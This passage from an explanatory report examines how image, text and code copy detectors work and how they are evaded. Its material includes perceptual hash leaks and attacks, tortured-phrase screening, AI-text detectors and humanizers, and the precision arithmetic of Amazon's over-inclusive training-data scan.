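where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall when the threshold is set at the nth pair. Suppose there are three true copies, and the list reads right, right, wrong, right. Recall rises by a third at each correct pair, where precision is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the score is 0.92. If the wrong pair had been the most confident one, precision would have been 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the score 0.64. A detector that is confident about false matches therefore scores badly even if it finds every copy.

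More than 200 participants took part in the final phase of the Facebook AI Image Similarity Challenge. In the track that allowed any method, the second-placed entry scored 0.8291 (Jeon, 2021, *2nd Place Solution to Facebook AI Image Similarity Challenge*). Jeon joined the query and a candidate side by side into one image and trained a network to predict whether the query was made from the candidate.

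*Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning entry combined 33 networks with separate fingerprints for many regions of each image, and needed about 900 gigabytes to store the fingerprints of the million references. The descriptor track limited entrants to 256 numbers per image, or about one gigabyte for the same references. Teams that entered both tracks scored up to 0.2 lower with descriptors. Facebook's system at the time searched billions of images a day against hundreds of millions of references. At that scale, the winner's fingerprints for 300 million references would have filled 270 terabytes.

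A detector that scores 0.83 would not necessarily catch 83% of copies on a real platform. The challenge used harder alterations than platforms usually see, which lowers the score. But copies are much rarer among a platform's uploads, and Douze and colleagues note that operators therefore use stricter thresholds, which catch fewer copies.

Newer detectors do better, though the gain is hard to measure. Lu and colleagues report 88.7% for a matcher and 72.6% for a descriptor on the challenge data. Researchers test on either the development queries or the harder final ones, so these figures may not be comparable with the 2021 results. The improvement comes from training, in which the software records where each pixel went during an edit and the network learns which patch of a copy corresponds to which patch of the original.

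Results on the challenge data also overstate how well detectors trained on similar data work on other images. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested several methods on 98,985 images unlike those in the challenge, mostly product photographs, with a threshold that lets one unrelated pair in ten million match. The 2021 challenge winner detected 75.5% of altered copies. SSCD, a descriptor introduced in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022), detected 71.2%, and a 64-bit image code from the open ISCC standard detected 42.7%. The methods ranked in the same order as on the challenge data, but the gaps between them were smaller.

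The 2021 final also included pictures with changes that the organisers had computed to mislead a particular neural network. These did little harm, and Papakipos and colleagues suggest this was because the attacks did not target the entrants' own networks and many entries combined several networks. But some entries were much more vulnerable when the attack had targeted one popular public network. One such entry had an average precision of 0.42 on those pictures, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 on pictures aimed at five more conventional networks. A detector may therefore share the weaknesses of similar public models even if its operator publishes nothing.

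### The disagreement over robustness

Two studies have tested perceptual hashes against deliberate evasion and reached opposite conclusions. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) tested PDQ and four versions of simpler public hashes, and reported that its attack got more than 99.9% of images past them while preserving the images' content. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash and reported "notable robustness".

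Both groups gave the attacker black-box access, including the hash of every picture submitted, but they differed in the limits they imposed.

The 2021 researchers examined proposals to scan pictures on users' devices before an encrypted messaging app sends them. Because the device computes the hash, they assumed an attacker could make it compute as many hashes as needed without the server detecting it. They also assumed the attacker knew the threshold. Their attack searched for the smallest change to a picture that worked, and allowed a larger one whenever a search failed.

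Madden and colleagues objected that an attacker may always succeed if allowed unlimited attempts and unlimited damage to the image. In their own tests, they stopped after about 5,000 queries per image, rejected any result that damaged the image beyond a fixed limit, and required a large change in the hash.

PDQ gives the best comparison because it is the only hash that both groups tested. Madden and colleagues report that the 2021 attack succeeded against PDQ in 73% of cases under a similar damage limit, with up to eight million queries. Their own attacks, with about 5,000 queries, succeeded in at most 1%. The limits on damage and the stricter standard would therefore explain the smaller part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the number of queries, although the two groups also used different attacks. At one query a second, 5,000 queries take under an hour and a half, and eight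 million take three months.

Madden and colleagues' main claim goes further than their results support. They tested only 100 images. Within the same limits, the most successful attack worked on 1% of them for PDQ, but on 28% and 92% for the other two hashes. Their evidence for robustness against evasion is good for PDQ but mixed for the three hashes together.

Madden and colleagues had more success with a defence in which the system flips a share of the hash bits at random. Hash bits already flip somewhat unpredictably when a picture changes slightly, which misleads an attacker who is using the hashes to decide how to alter the picture. Adding random flips made this worse for the attacker, and the success rate of the strongest attacks fell sharply. The random flips also make the hashes of genuine copies less exact.

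When a platform matches pictures on its own servers, an ordinary uploader never sees the hash and learns at most whether the upload went through, which is much less information than the attacker had in either test. If the algorithm leaks, however, the attacker is in the same position as in the 2021 test, and one who also understands the algorithm doesn't need to guess.

### How the algorithms became public

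The three hashes that Madden and colleagues tested reached outsiders in different ways:

| Hash | Maker and year | Length | How outsiders got the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft, 2009 | 1,152 bits | Leaked software, then a description by researchers in March 2026 |
| PDQ | Facebook, 2019 | 256 bits | Facebook published it |
| NeuralHash | Apple, 2021 | 96 bits | A developer extracted it from iPhone software in August 2021 |

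Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would use a neural network called NeuralHash to hash photos being uploaded to iCloud and compare them with a list of known abuse images. Within weeks a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar had extracted the network. The security expert Bruce Schneier noted on 18 August that the network was already in iOS 14.3 (*Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*). Another developer soon produced two different pictures with the same hash.

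Apple replied that the extracted code was a generic version, not the final one, as MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* reports. Apple had also planned to take no action until an account passed 30 matches. A second, unpublished algorithm on its servers would then check the results, and a person would review them.

Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a security blog post, explains that these checks protect innocent users much better than they prevent evasion. To frame someone, an attacker must make a harmless picture match an entry on a secret list, get it past the second algorithm, and fool a human reviewer. An evader only needs the first comparison to fail, because the later checks apply only to pictures that it flags. The author found no clear countermeasure to evasion except keeping NeuralHash secret, which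 conflicted with Apple's promise that outsiders could verify the system. The author added that the design assumed nobody would seriously try to evade it, because users could simply turn off iCloud photo storage.

Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. But NeuralHash remains on its devices for a purpose Apple has not disclosed, according to *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026). Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted the network again, from an iPhone running the later iOS 16.2.

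PhotoDNA stayed secret for much longer. Microsoft requires its users to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the software runs on companies' servers, not on customers' phones. More than 150 organisations use it, by the European Commission's count. Several leaks eventually gave researchers working copies, so they could compute the hash of any picture without knowing how the software calculated it.

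PhotoDNA's steps became public in March 2026, 17 years after its release. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives a mathematical description of a function that produced the same results as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images, and reports that attackers who know the function can reliably avoid matches and cause false ones.

The researchers had informed Microsoft before publishing. According to the security news site CyberInsider, the company confirmed that at least some of the attacks work against the version now in use. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had also told Apple and Microsoft of their separate finding that unaltered pictures of different people can have the same or nearly the same hash. Apple reproduced all their results and said it was investigating solutions. The researchers describe their discussions with Microsoft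 as constructive.

### What secrecy protects, and for how long

Matching on a server hides both the hash and the algorithm from the uploader. The history of PhotoDNA suggests that this secrecy can last for many years, but one careless organisation with a copy of the algorithm could expose it. An algorithm on a phone stays secret only until somebody looks for it. NeuralHash had been on iPhones before Apple's announcement without attracting notice, but its secrecy lasted only weeks once people had a reason to search for it.

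This difference matters for the European Union's proposed Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which critics say could lead to indiscriminate scanning of private messages. In encrypted services, scanning would have to happen on users' devices, so every user would have a copy of the matching software. *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that by 1 December 2026, 594 scientists and security researchers had signed a letter against the plan that calls perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". The Council was due to discuss the proposal on 8 December.

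If a user keeps uploading altered versions of a blocked picture, the operator can limit the number of attempts, delay its response, or close the account. For abuse images, each attempt also puts the attacker at risk, because US law requires providers to report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These protections stop working once attackers can run the algorithm on their own computers, because they can then test altered images without uploading them.

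The operator can replace a leaked algorithm, but this takes longer than changing a password. Ofcom found that computing a new hash requires the original files, which most companies that match abuse images have never held. The organisations that hold the files would have to compute new hashes, and every company using the hash list would have to change its software. Until then, the old and new systems must run side by side.

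Several designs avoid the need to fully replace a leaked algorithm. Facebook computes several fingerprints for each upload, using both conventional and learned hashes, so a picture altered to avoid one may still match another. Apple planned to keep a second algorithm on its servers for a similar reason, although it would have checked only images the first had flagged. *Double Down on Defense* proposes a protection that operators can add to learned hashes already in use without retraining them.

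Another option is to make part of the hash depend on a secret key. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* tested a version that uses a key to reduce the output of a public network to 256 bits. It detected 51.9% of altered copies, against 61.2% for the network's full output, which takes 48 times as much storage. An operator who has kept the full outputs could change the key after a leak and recompute the hashes without the original pictures. But the network is still public, so an attacker could study it and look for image changes that disturb its output whatever the key is.

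A filter still has some use after its algorithm leaks, because most of what it stops may come from people who repost a file as they found it, and they gain nothing from knowing the algorithm. Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images, argues in *Separating fact from fiction* (2026) that matching prevents the constant re-uploading of material that has sometimes circulated for decades. Sexton describes matching as one layer alongside classifiers for unknown images, behavioural signals and human review.

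Sexton also writes that tools such as PhotoDNA can recognise images that somebody has modified to evade detection. Since March, that claim has been safe only for evaders who lack the algorithm. One skilled person can alter a picture, and many others can then share the altered version. The operator can add that version to the reference set as soon as somebody finds it, as Facebook did with the Christchurch video. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* warns that listing some altered versions would not catch the others, because its attack produced a wide variety of them from the same picture.

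## Text matching in universities and journals

Text, like sound, has an order, so software that looks for copied prose can confirm a match by aligning the two texts. Universities and journals have relied on this check for more than two decades. The largest supplier, Turnitin, dates from 1999 and counts more than 16,000 customers in 185 countries and territories. Most people who try to evade these checks are students and authors who want credit for someone else's words.

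### From essay to percentage

A plagiarism checker starts by splitting a text into overlapping runs of words. AI developers use similar runs to filter training data. Turnitin keeps its algorithm secret, but winnowing, a widely used method that Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken published in 2003, shows what such software has to achieve.

Take runs of five words. The software turns each run into a number with a hash function, so a text of 1,000 words yields 996 numbers. Storing all of them for billions of web pages would take a lot of space, so the software keeps only some. It can't simply keep every tenth one, because a copied paragraph seldom starts at the same word count in the essay as in the source, and the two texts would then keep different runs. Winnowing instead slides a window over the numbers and keeps the smallest in each window. With a window of four and the numbers

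53, 12, 87, 40, 66, 31, 90

the first two windows both keep 12 and the next two both keep 31, so the software stores two numbers out of seven.

If each run has k words and each window has w numbers, any passage that two texts share produces at least one stored number in common, provided it has at least

t = k + w − 1

words. Here t is 8. A shared passage of eight words contains four consecutive runs, which fill a whole window. The numbers in that window are the same in both texts, and so is the smallest of them. Larger values of k and w save space and avoid accidental matches on stock phrases, but let longer copied passages through.

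The software then looks up the stored numbers in its reference set. Turnitin's set contains current and old versions of web pages that its crawler has collected, published articles, and every assignment submitted to the system. Smaller vendors often have no such collection and use a search engine instead. For example, Copyscape uses Google, and PlagScan uses Microsoft's Bing.

Next, the software groups hits that follow each other in the same order in both texts, extends each group as far as the wording agrees, and joins groups separated by only a few words. It highlights the resulting passages, names a source for each, and reports a percentage:

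similarity = 100 × (words inside matched passages) / (words in the document)

The similarity score measures overlap, which is not the same as plagiarism. A 1,000-word essay with a 150-word quotation and its source, a 70-word reference list and 30 words of stock phrases could score 25% without being plagiarised. Another essay of the same length could score only 12% despite containing 120 words pasted from a website without acknowledgement, which is plagiarism.

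Foltýnek and colleagues urged vendors to stop reporting a single percentage because institutions misuse it to make decisions. They suggested reporting the longest match, the number of matches and the number of apparent synonym substitutions instead. They also warned that one large copy can look like many small ones. For example, many websites host old versions of Wikipedia articles, and the software may credit each sentence of a copied article to a different site.

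### The 2020 comparison

Foltýnek and colleagues invited 63 vendors to join their test, and 15 systems completed it. The researchers prepared documents in Czech, English, German, Italian, Latvian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish. In each language they took a Wikipedia article and another online source, copied a third of the text unchanged, replaced words with synonyms in another third, and paraphrased the rest by hand. They also assembled texts from five sources and translated an English Wikipedia article, half with Google Translate and half by hand. Two or three people scored every report from 0 (at most one sentence found) to 5 (almost all of the copied text found).

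The first column of figures below gives the average published scores of all 15 systems. Urkund, a Swedish system, scored best on unchanged text. Akademia, from Kosovo, was the only system that analysed meaning.

| Treatment of the source | Average of 15 systems | Turnitin | Urkund | Akademia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied unchanged | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Synonyms replaced by hand | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
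| Paraphrased by hand | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Translated | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Even unchanged copies received only about half marks, mostly because the systems did not have the sources. No system found the Slovak open-access paper, and only one found a Czech student thesis that was publicly available on a university's website. Nearly every system covers Wikipedia, so scores on text copied from it better show the effect of disguise alone. On this text, replacing words with synonyms by hand lowered the better systems' scores only slightly, while paraphrasing lowered them by more than half. Turnitin, for example, scored 4.9 for unchanged text, 4.2 after synonym replacement and 2.0 after paraphrase.

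Translation evaded almost all detection. The translated documents usually matched only in their reference lists, because citations look much the same in any language. Foltýnek and colleagues advise teachers to treat a cluster of matching references as a possible sign of a translated source. Some systems also matched Slovak texts translated into Czech, but only on words identical in the two languages. Akademia's performance dropped much less than the other systems' between copied and translated text. It let the user choose a language to check against, but its reference set was much smaller, so it did worse than most on unchanged text.

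The systems did better in widely spoken languages. Turnitin, for example, averaged 3.7 in English and 1.6 in Czech. Ten of the 15 systems did better on texts assembled from five sources than on texts from one, probably because a system that lacks one source may still have another.

No system in the comparison reached the range the researchers had defined as useful. The results may still make the industry look better than it is, because most of the vendors they approached did not take part. Several of the researchers disclosed that they had organised conferences that four of the vendors sponsored.

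### Automatic paraphrase

The 2020 test used human paraphrase, which takes effort. A text spinner, a program or website that replaces words with synonyms, takes none. In 2021 researchers tested Turnitin and PlagScan on 160 documents made from Wikipedia articles, scientific preprints and student theses. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, left 40 of these unaltered and ran the other 120 through two commercial paraphrasing services, using the second service at two strengths. The systems reported these average percentages of matching text:

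| Version | Turnitin, Wikipedia | Turnitin, preprints | PlagScan, Wikipedia | PlagScan, preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.7 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 44.6 |
| First service | 30.2 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Second service, default | 74.5 | 58.5 | 19.1 | 9.2 |
| Second service, more changes | 50.1 | 38.8 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The second service replaced 12.6% of the words at its default strength and 19.4% at the higher one. A small calculation shows why such modest changes do so much damage. Suppose a service leaves each word unchanged with probability p, and the checker counts a word as matched only if it lies in an unbroken run of at least n unchanged words. The expected share of matched words is then

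pⁿ · [n − (n − 1)p]

For n = 5, replacing 12.6% of the words leaves 77% of the text matched, and replacing 19.4% leaves 60%. Turnitin's figures for Wikipedia fell by a similar amount, to 75% and 51% of the unaltered value. Turnitin matched much less of the first service's output than of the second's at its higher strength, although both changed about as many words, so the number of changed words alone does not determine how much text is matched.

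Turnitin reported only a 5.4% match for unaltered text from theses, evidently because its reference set contained few of them. The sources from preprints and Wikipedia were usually available for comparison, and the systems mostly identified them correctly. But a match of a few per cent looks the same as the accidental overlap in an honest essay, and Wahle and colleagues concluded that the plagiarism would often go unnoticed.

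The researchers also tried a different approach, which ignores the source and looks for signs of the spinner. They trained language models on about 200,000 paragraphs, half of which the first service had rewritten, to tell spun text from original text. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best model, Longformer, scored 99.7% on new text from the service it had trained on and 71.6% on text from the other service. Human readers who knew they were looking for machine paraphrase were right 78.4% of the time for the first service and 65.6% for the second. Some recognised it by oddities such as lower-case letters in acronyms.

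Changing more words makes a copy harder to find by text matching, but it made copies easier for these classifiers to detect. When the second service changed more words, the average score of the simpler classifiers rose by 5.6 points. However, the large drop in scores between the two services means that a classifier of this kind works well only against the disguises it was trained on.

### When the disguise became the evidence

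*Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) reported strange expressions in published papers, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "flag to clamor" for signal to noise, and its title is still the name for them. Text spinners produce these expressions because they replace words one at a time, without recognizing fixed terms. "Breast cancer" becomes "bosom peril" and "ant colony" becomes "subterranean insect settlement", phrases that a scientist who knows the field would be unlikely to write.

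The researchers first searched the literature for 30 such phrases. The journal with the most hits was Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 108 days in early 2020 to 25 days in early 2021, and many papers shared the same dates for submission, revision and acceptance, which suggested that its editorial checks were also deficient.

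Since then their website, the Problematic Paper Screener, has searched a database of about 130 million publications for a growing list of phrases. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) gives the figures for October 2021, and *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) gives those for early 2025. The latest length of the list is in *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*, from Retraction Watch, a blog that tracks withdrawn papers. The latest number of papers is in Times Higher Education's *'Retract papers based on flawed citations,' urges integrity tsar* (2026).

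| Date | Phrases on the list | Papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 276 | 1,694 |
| February 2025 | 6,545 | 18,582 |
| February 2026 | more than 8,000 | about 25,000 |

The list is itself a reference set, but it contains traces left by a tool rather than original works. A paper containing "bosom peril" is therefore suspicious even if the text it copied is not on the internet.

Searching for tortured phrases also produces false matches. Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* shows a paper only if it contains at least five listed phrases or one obvious one. The papers it shows are 3% of those with at least one listed phrase, which implies that more than 800,000 papers contain one. Most of the papers it leaves out are probably innocent, because some listed phrases also have ordinary uses. Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific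 Literature* includes "activity unit", which occurs in more than 35,000 papers and which a biochemist might write without using paraphrasing software.

Requiring a paper to contain several tortured phrases reduces false matches, and a person then checks the paper. In October 2021 users had confirmed 744 suspect papers, but 1,344 were still waiting to be checked. Finding new phrases also takes expert time. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) presents software that proposes candidates with a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.61, so experts must reject about four in ten.

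The method works less well where terms are less fixed. Clausse and colleagues tried it on the social sciences by looking for abbreviations that no longer fit the words before them, such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)". The software flagged 9,322 documents in one repository. Most of the 5,048 that the researchers had checked were false matches, often because a foreign institution's initials came from its original name rather than its English one. They found only five more problematic documents.

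Authors sometimes defend the phrases as regional or personal style. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) argues that people who write awkward English still tend to know the technical terms of their own field. This is plausible, but it is one researcher's opinion rather than a measurement. A translation program could also mangle a term the author used correctly in another language, which is another reason for a person to read the paper before accusing anyone.

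### From retraction to refusal

Publishers at first used the list to find and retract papers they had already published. Cabanac (2025), in *Problematic Paper Screener*, says it contributed to more than 1,000 retractions. Clausse and colleagues count about 2,900 retractions among the papers flagged by February 2025, or roughly one in six. In October 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reported that IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, had retracted nearly 100 conference papers. One of them discussed "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" instead of smart grids and smart homes.

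On 17 July 2025 Springer Nature, one of the largest academic publishers, began running the check when manuscripts are submitted. Its tool uses the public list, and the company withdraws manuscripts that contain a number of the phrases, according to *Springer Nature expands its portfolio of research integrity tools* (2025). The announcement doesn't give the threshold or an error rate. Many other publishers and software vendors also use the list, including Elsevier, Wiley, IEEE and Taylor & Francis, according to Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

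Publishing the list lets a company that sells fake papers search its own products for the listed phrases. But restoring the correct terms takes some knowledge of the subject and makes the text slightly more similar to its source again. Publication has also let readers add phrases from fields the three founders did not know.

In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the database search with a program that publishers can run on a manuscript's text. The two methods' results overlapped by only 58% on papers from one publisher. Of 200 results examined, both methods found the same listed phrases in 100. The disagreements had technical causes, such as special characters that the database had indexed wrongly or phrases in tables that the new program skipped. A paper can therefore escape detection even if it contains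 listed phrases.

### Paraphrase by language model

All of this depends on spinners using poor synonyms. A language model chooses each word based on the words around it, and in a medical text "breast" is far more likely than "bosom" before "cancer". It therefore keeps established terms while rewording the sentences around them.

In 2021, Cabanac and colleagues initially suspected that advanced language models might be producing tortured phrases. The publisher Sage also assumed this in October 2025, when it retracted a 2022 paper on heart disease that contained "cardiovascular breakdown" for heart failure. Retraction Watch reports that Cabanac objected that his group had reproduced tortured phrases with a spinner but had failed to do so with language models. Sage corrected its notice in January 2026. Cabanac adds that models may one day produce such phrases if enough published papers contain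 them.

Language models leave traces in papers only when people are careless. By January 2025 the Screener had found just over 70 papers with leftovers from ChatGPT such as "Regenerate Response", compared with nearly 19,000 with at least five tortured phrases. The growing total of tortured papers is no evidence that the method still catches current fraud, because the list of phrases has grown and the software searches old papers as well as new ones. The total would rise even if everybody had stopped using spinners.

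Without such phrases, both people and software struggle to detect paraphrased plagiarism. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) compares trained models with human readers on two collections of it. The models were right in 89.6% of cases and the readers in 78.4% for Wikipedia articles, compared with 66.5% and 55.7% for scientific preprints. Guessing would give about 50%. In a 2022 study from the thesis, GPT-3 and T5 did the rewriting, and readers recognised the rewritten text 53% of the time.

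Text matching works no better when a model writes an essay from scratch, because there is no single source to find. In 2023 Khalil and Er ran 50 ChatGPT essays through Turnitin and its sister product iThenticate, and 40 came out as highly original.

### Turnitin's successive detectors

Turnitin introduced a classifier for AI-written text in April 2023. It cuts a paper into overlapping segments of a few hundred words, estimates how likely it is that a model wrote each sentence, and reports the percentage of text it attributes to AI next to the similarity score. According to company figures reported by the trade site EdTechReview, the classifier checked almost 200 million papers in its first year and attributed a substantial share of the text to AI in over 22 million of them, or about 11%. Turnitin said the classifier would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of wholly human papers if scores below 20%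 were ignored.

Several researchers from the 2020 comparison tested 14 AI detectors, including Turnitin's, in 2023. All were less than 80% accurate, and they tended to label AI text as human. After a paraphrasing tool had reworked the AI text, the detectors recognised only about a quarter of it.

Disguising AI essays this way also makes the detector's remaining flags less reliable. Suppose 1,000 students submit AI essays, 10,000 submit their own, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If it catches 850 of the AI essays, 100 of its 950 flags are wrong, or about one in ten. If paraphrasing reduces the number caught to 250, 100 of 350 flags are wrong, or more than one in four. Honest students are no more likely to be flagged than before, but a flag is much weaker evidence that a student used AI.

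On 16 July 2024 Turnitin added a feature to detect this disguise. FSCJ's *More Insights with Turnitin’s AI Paraphrasing Detection* (2024), a notice from a Florida college, explains that the feature marks passages that an AI probably wrote and a text spinner then modified. According to the University of Bristol's *New Turnitin AI paraphrasing detection [Updated]*, it runs automatically and shows its results in the AI writing report. Because the feature looks for AI text, it does not address the older practice of spinning somebody else's article.

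Companies had begun to sell "humanizers", which rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Masrour, Emi and Spero examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools in *DAMAGE* (2025) and found that many existing detectors failed on their output. They trained their own detector on humanized examples, and it kept a low false-positive rate while recognising output from tools left out of its training data. It also remained effective against a model they trained to evade it. These results are encouraging, but all three researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection, and they were testing their own product.

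Turnitin next began to examine how a text is written. Clarity, its online workspace where students write, revise and receive feedback, became generally available on 15 July 2025 (TechIntelPro, *Turnitin Launches Clarity to Promote Responsible AI in Education*, 2025). Teachers can see how the text developed and whether it arrived in large pasted blocks. A humanizer does not hide the pasting, though a student could still retype a text from another screen. The approach also requires control over the writer, so it does not help a journal editor who receives a finished manuscript with no record of how it was written.

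In August 2025 Turnitin extended its AI detector to text that humanizers had altered. This was the second kind of disguised AI text the company had added since it began detecting AI text a little over two years earlier.

### False accusations

Unlike a matching report, an AI score comes with no source to compare with the suspected text. A wrongly flagged student can offer drafts or notes but has no matched passage to dispute.

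Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted about 75,000 papers to Turnitin in the previous year, and even at the promised error rate of 1%, some 750 would have been wrongly labelled. Australian Catholic University abandoned the tool in March 2025. In October 2025, ABC News reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, and had dismissed roughly a quarter of all referrals after investigation. Not every referral came from the software, so these figures don't measure its error rate, but they give an idea of how many students had to defend themselves.

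The errors may also affect some writers more than others. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that seven AI detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Detectors of that generation relied on predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable. Turnitin's detector was not among the seven. A provider that stored its models' outputs could instead compare an essay with those, which would make it possible to show a source again.

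### Program code

Teachers of programming have had their own matching software since the 1990s. The best-known systems are MOSS, from Alex Aiken at Stanford University, and JPlag, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Both start with normalisation, which removes irrelevant differences before programs are compared. They discard comments and spacing and replace the programmer's chosen names with a general symbol. "total = total + price" and "sum = sum + cost" then become the same sequence of symbols, so renaming everything in a copied program does not prevent a match.

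MOSS selects fingerprints from these sequences by winnowing. JPlag compares two programs directly. It finds the longest run of symbols that they share, sets it aside, finds the next longest, and stops when the remaining runs are too short to mean anything. If the runs cover c symbols of each program, and the programs have a and b symbols in total, their similarity is

2c / (a + b)

A student who wanted to defeat these systems by hand had to restructure the program, which takes some of the skill the assignment was meant to test. In 2020 Devore-McDonald and Berger showed that software could disguise copies automatically by adding statements that did not change what the code did. Each added statement interrupted a run of matching code, much as a replaced word does in prose, and the disguised copies got past both MOSS and JPlag.

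Sağlam and colleagues, who work on JPlag, responded in 2024 with a further normalisation step. Before comparing two programs, their method works out which statements depend on which others. It then removes the added material by dropping statements that don't affect the result, and puts the rest into a standard order. On several collections of real student programs, this defeated the automatic disguise while keeping false matches low.

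The defence works because a program has a precise meaning that software can analyse, and a statement with no effect still has no effect however it is written. No such procedure exists for English. A checker can ignore capital letters, punctuation and look-alike characters from other alphabets, and it can reduce known synonyms to a common form, but it cannot reduce every paraphrase of a sentence to the same standard version.

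## What a looser threshold costs

Operators who can't undo a copy's disguise usually accept weaker matches instead. Loosening the threshold recovers some altered copies without a new algorithm or new reference works. But the gain is limited to the copies the filter had been missing, while any other item it scans could become a false match. Where real copies are rare, false matches soon outnumber them.

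### Rare copies and precision

Write π for the share of copies in the scanned material, r for recall and f for the false-match rate. Then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

When copies are rare, most flags are right only if the false-match rate f is below about rπ, where r is the share of copies the filter catches and π is the share of items that are copies. If f is one in ten thousand and only one item in a million is a copy, at least 99 flags in 100 are wrong.

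In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million uploads were copies, and precision was 75% at the looser threshold and 97% at the stricter one. If only ten of the million are copies, the looser threshold flags 9 copies and 300 unrelated files, and the stricter one flags 7 copies and 20 unrelated files. Precision falls to 3% at the looser threshold and 26% at the stricter one. The looser threshold catches two more copies but also flags 280 more unrelated files.

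### Amazon's scan of training data

In 2025 Amazon checked images and videos from the public web before training its AI models on them. Its software compared them with a database of known child sexual abuse images of real victims. Amazon says that it scanned billions of items and flagged 1,098,047. It removed all of these before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. People later reviewed the flagged items, confirmed 4,376 and rejected 1,093,671. Therefore

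precision = 4,376 / 1,098,047 ≈ 0.4%

and there were 1,093,671 / 4,376 ≈ 250 false matches for each real one.

Amazon does not say how many billions it scanned. If we assume two billion, the false-match rate was

f = 1,093,671 / (2,000,000,000 − 4,376) ≈ 0.055%

or about one harmless item in 1,800. On that assumption the software correctly passed more than 99.9% of the harmless items, yet 99.6% of its flags were wrong, because it found only one real image or video in about 457,000 items.

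For half of the flags to be right, the software could have made no more than 4,376 false matches, or about one in 457,000 harmless items. For 90% precision, the rate would have to be about one in four million. If the scan was larger or smaller than assumed, these rates would change, but the improvement needed would not. To reach 50% precision, Amazon would have had to cut its false matches by a factor of 250 without losing any real ones.

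A stricter threshold would probably have missed some of the 4,376, but Amazon's figures don't show how many. They also don't show how many listed images got through even the loose threshold. The figures therefore give an exact count of false matches but not of the extra images the loose threshold caught.

The false positives came from the threshold and the scale of the scan. In a Bloomberg story that The Star carried as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a company spokesperson said Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that this produced a high percentage of false positives. The published accounts don't suggest that anyone altered images to evade the scan. Successful evasion would have produced missed matches, which Amazon did not count.

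The threshold was reasonable for cleaning training data, since a developer that discards a million harmless items out of two billion loses 0.05% of its data. Problems arose because Amazon used the same threshold to decide what to report.

### What happened to the reports

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports that year with a link to generative AI, more than 1.1 million of them from Amazon's AI division. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts about 12,000 reports, apart from Amazon's, of abuse material found in AI training data. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports were "inactionable". They contained almost nothing about where the material came from, so NCMEC could not have it taken down and police could not look for the people who had shared it. Amazon replied that it lacked this information because of how it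 sourced the data.

The false matches also misled the public. The Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for very different reasons. In the first half of 2025 NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that box ticked. Amazon sent 380,000 of them, none of which concerned an AI-generated image and most of which concerned no abuse image at all. The New York Times ran a headline that treated the total as evidence that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, and the press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim.

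NCMEC could not have caught the errors itself. It told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash, and that it had learned of the false matches only in January 2026.

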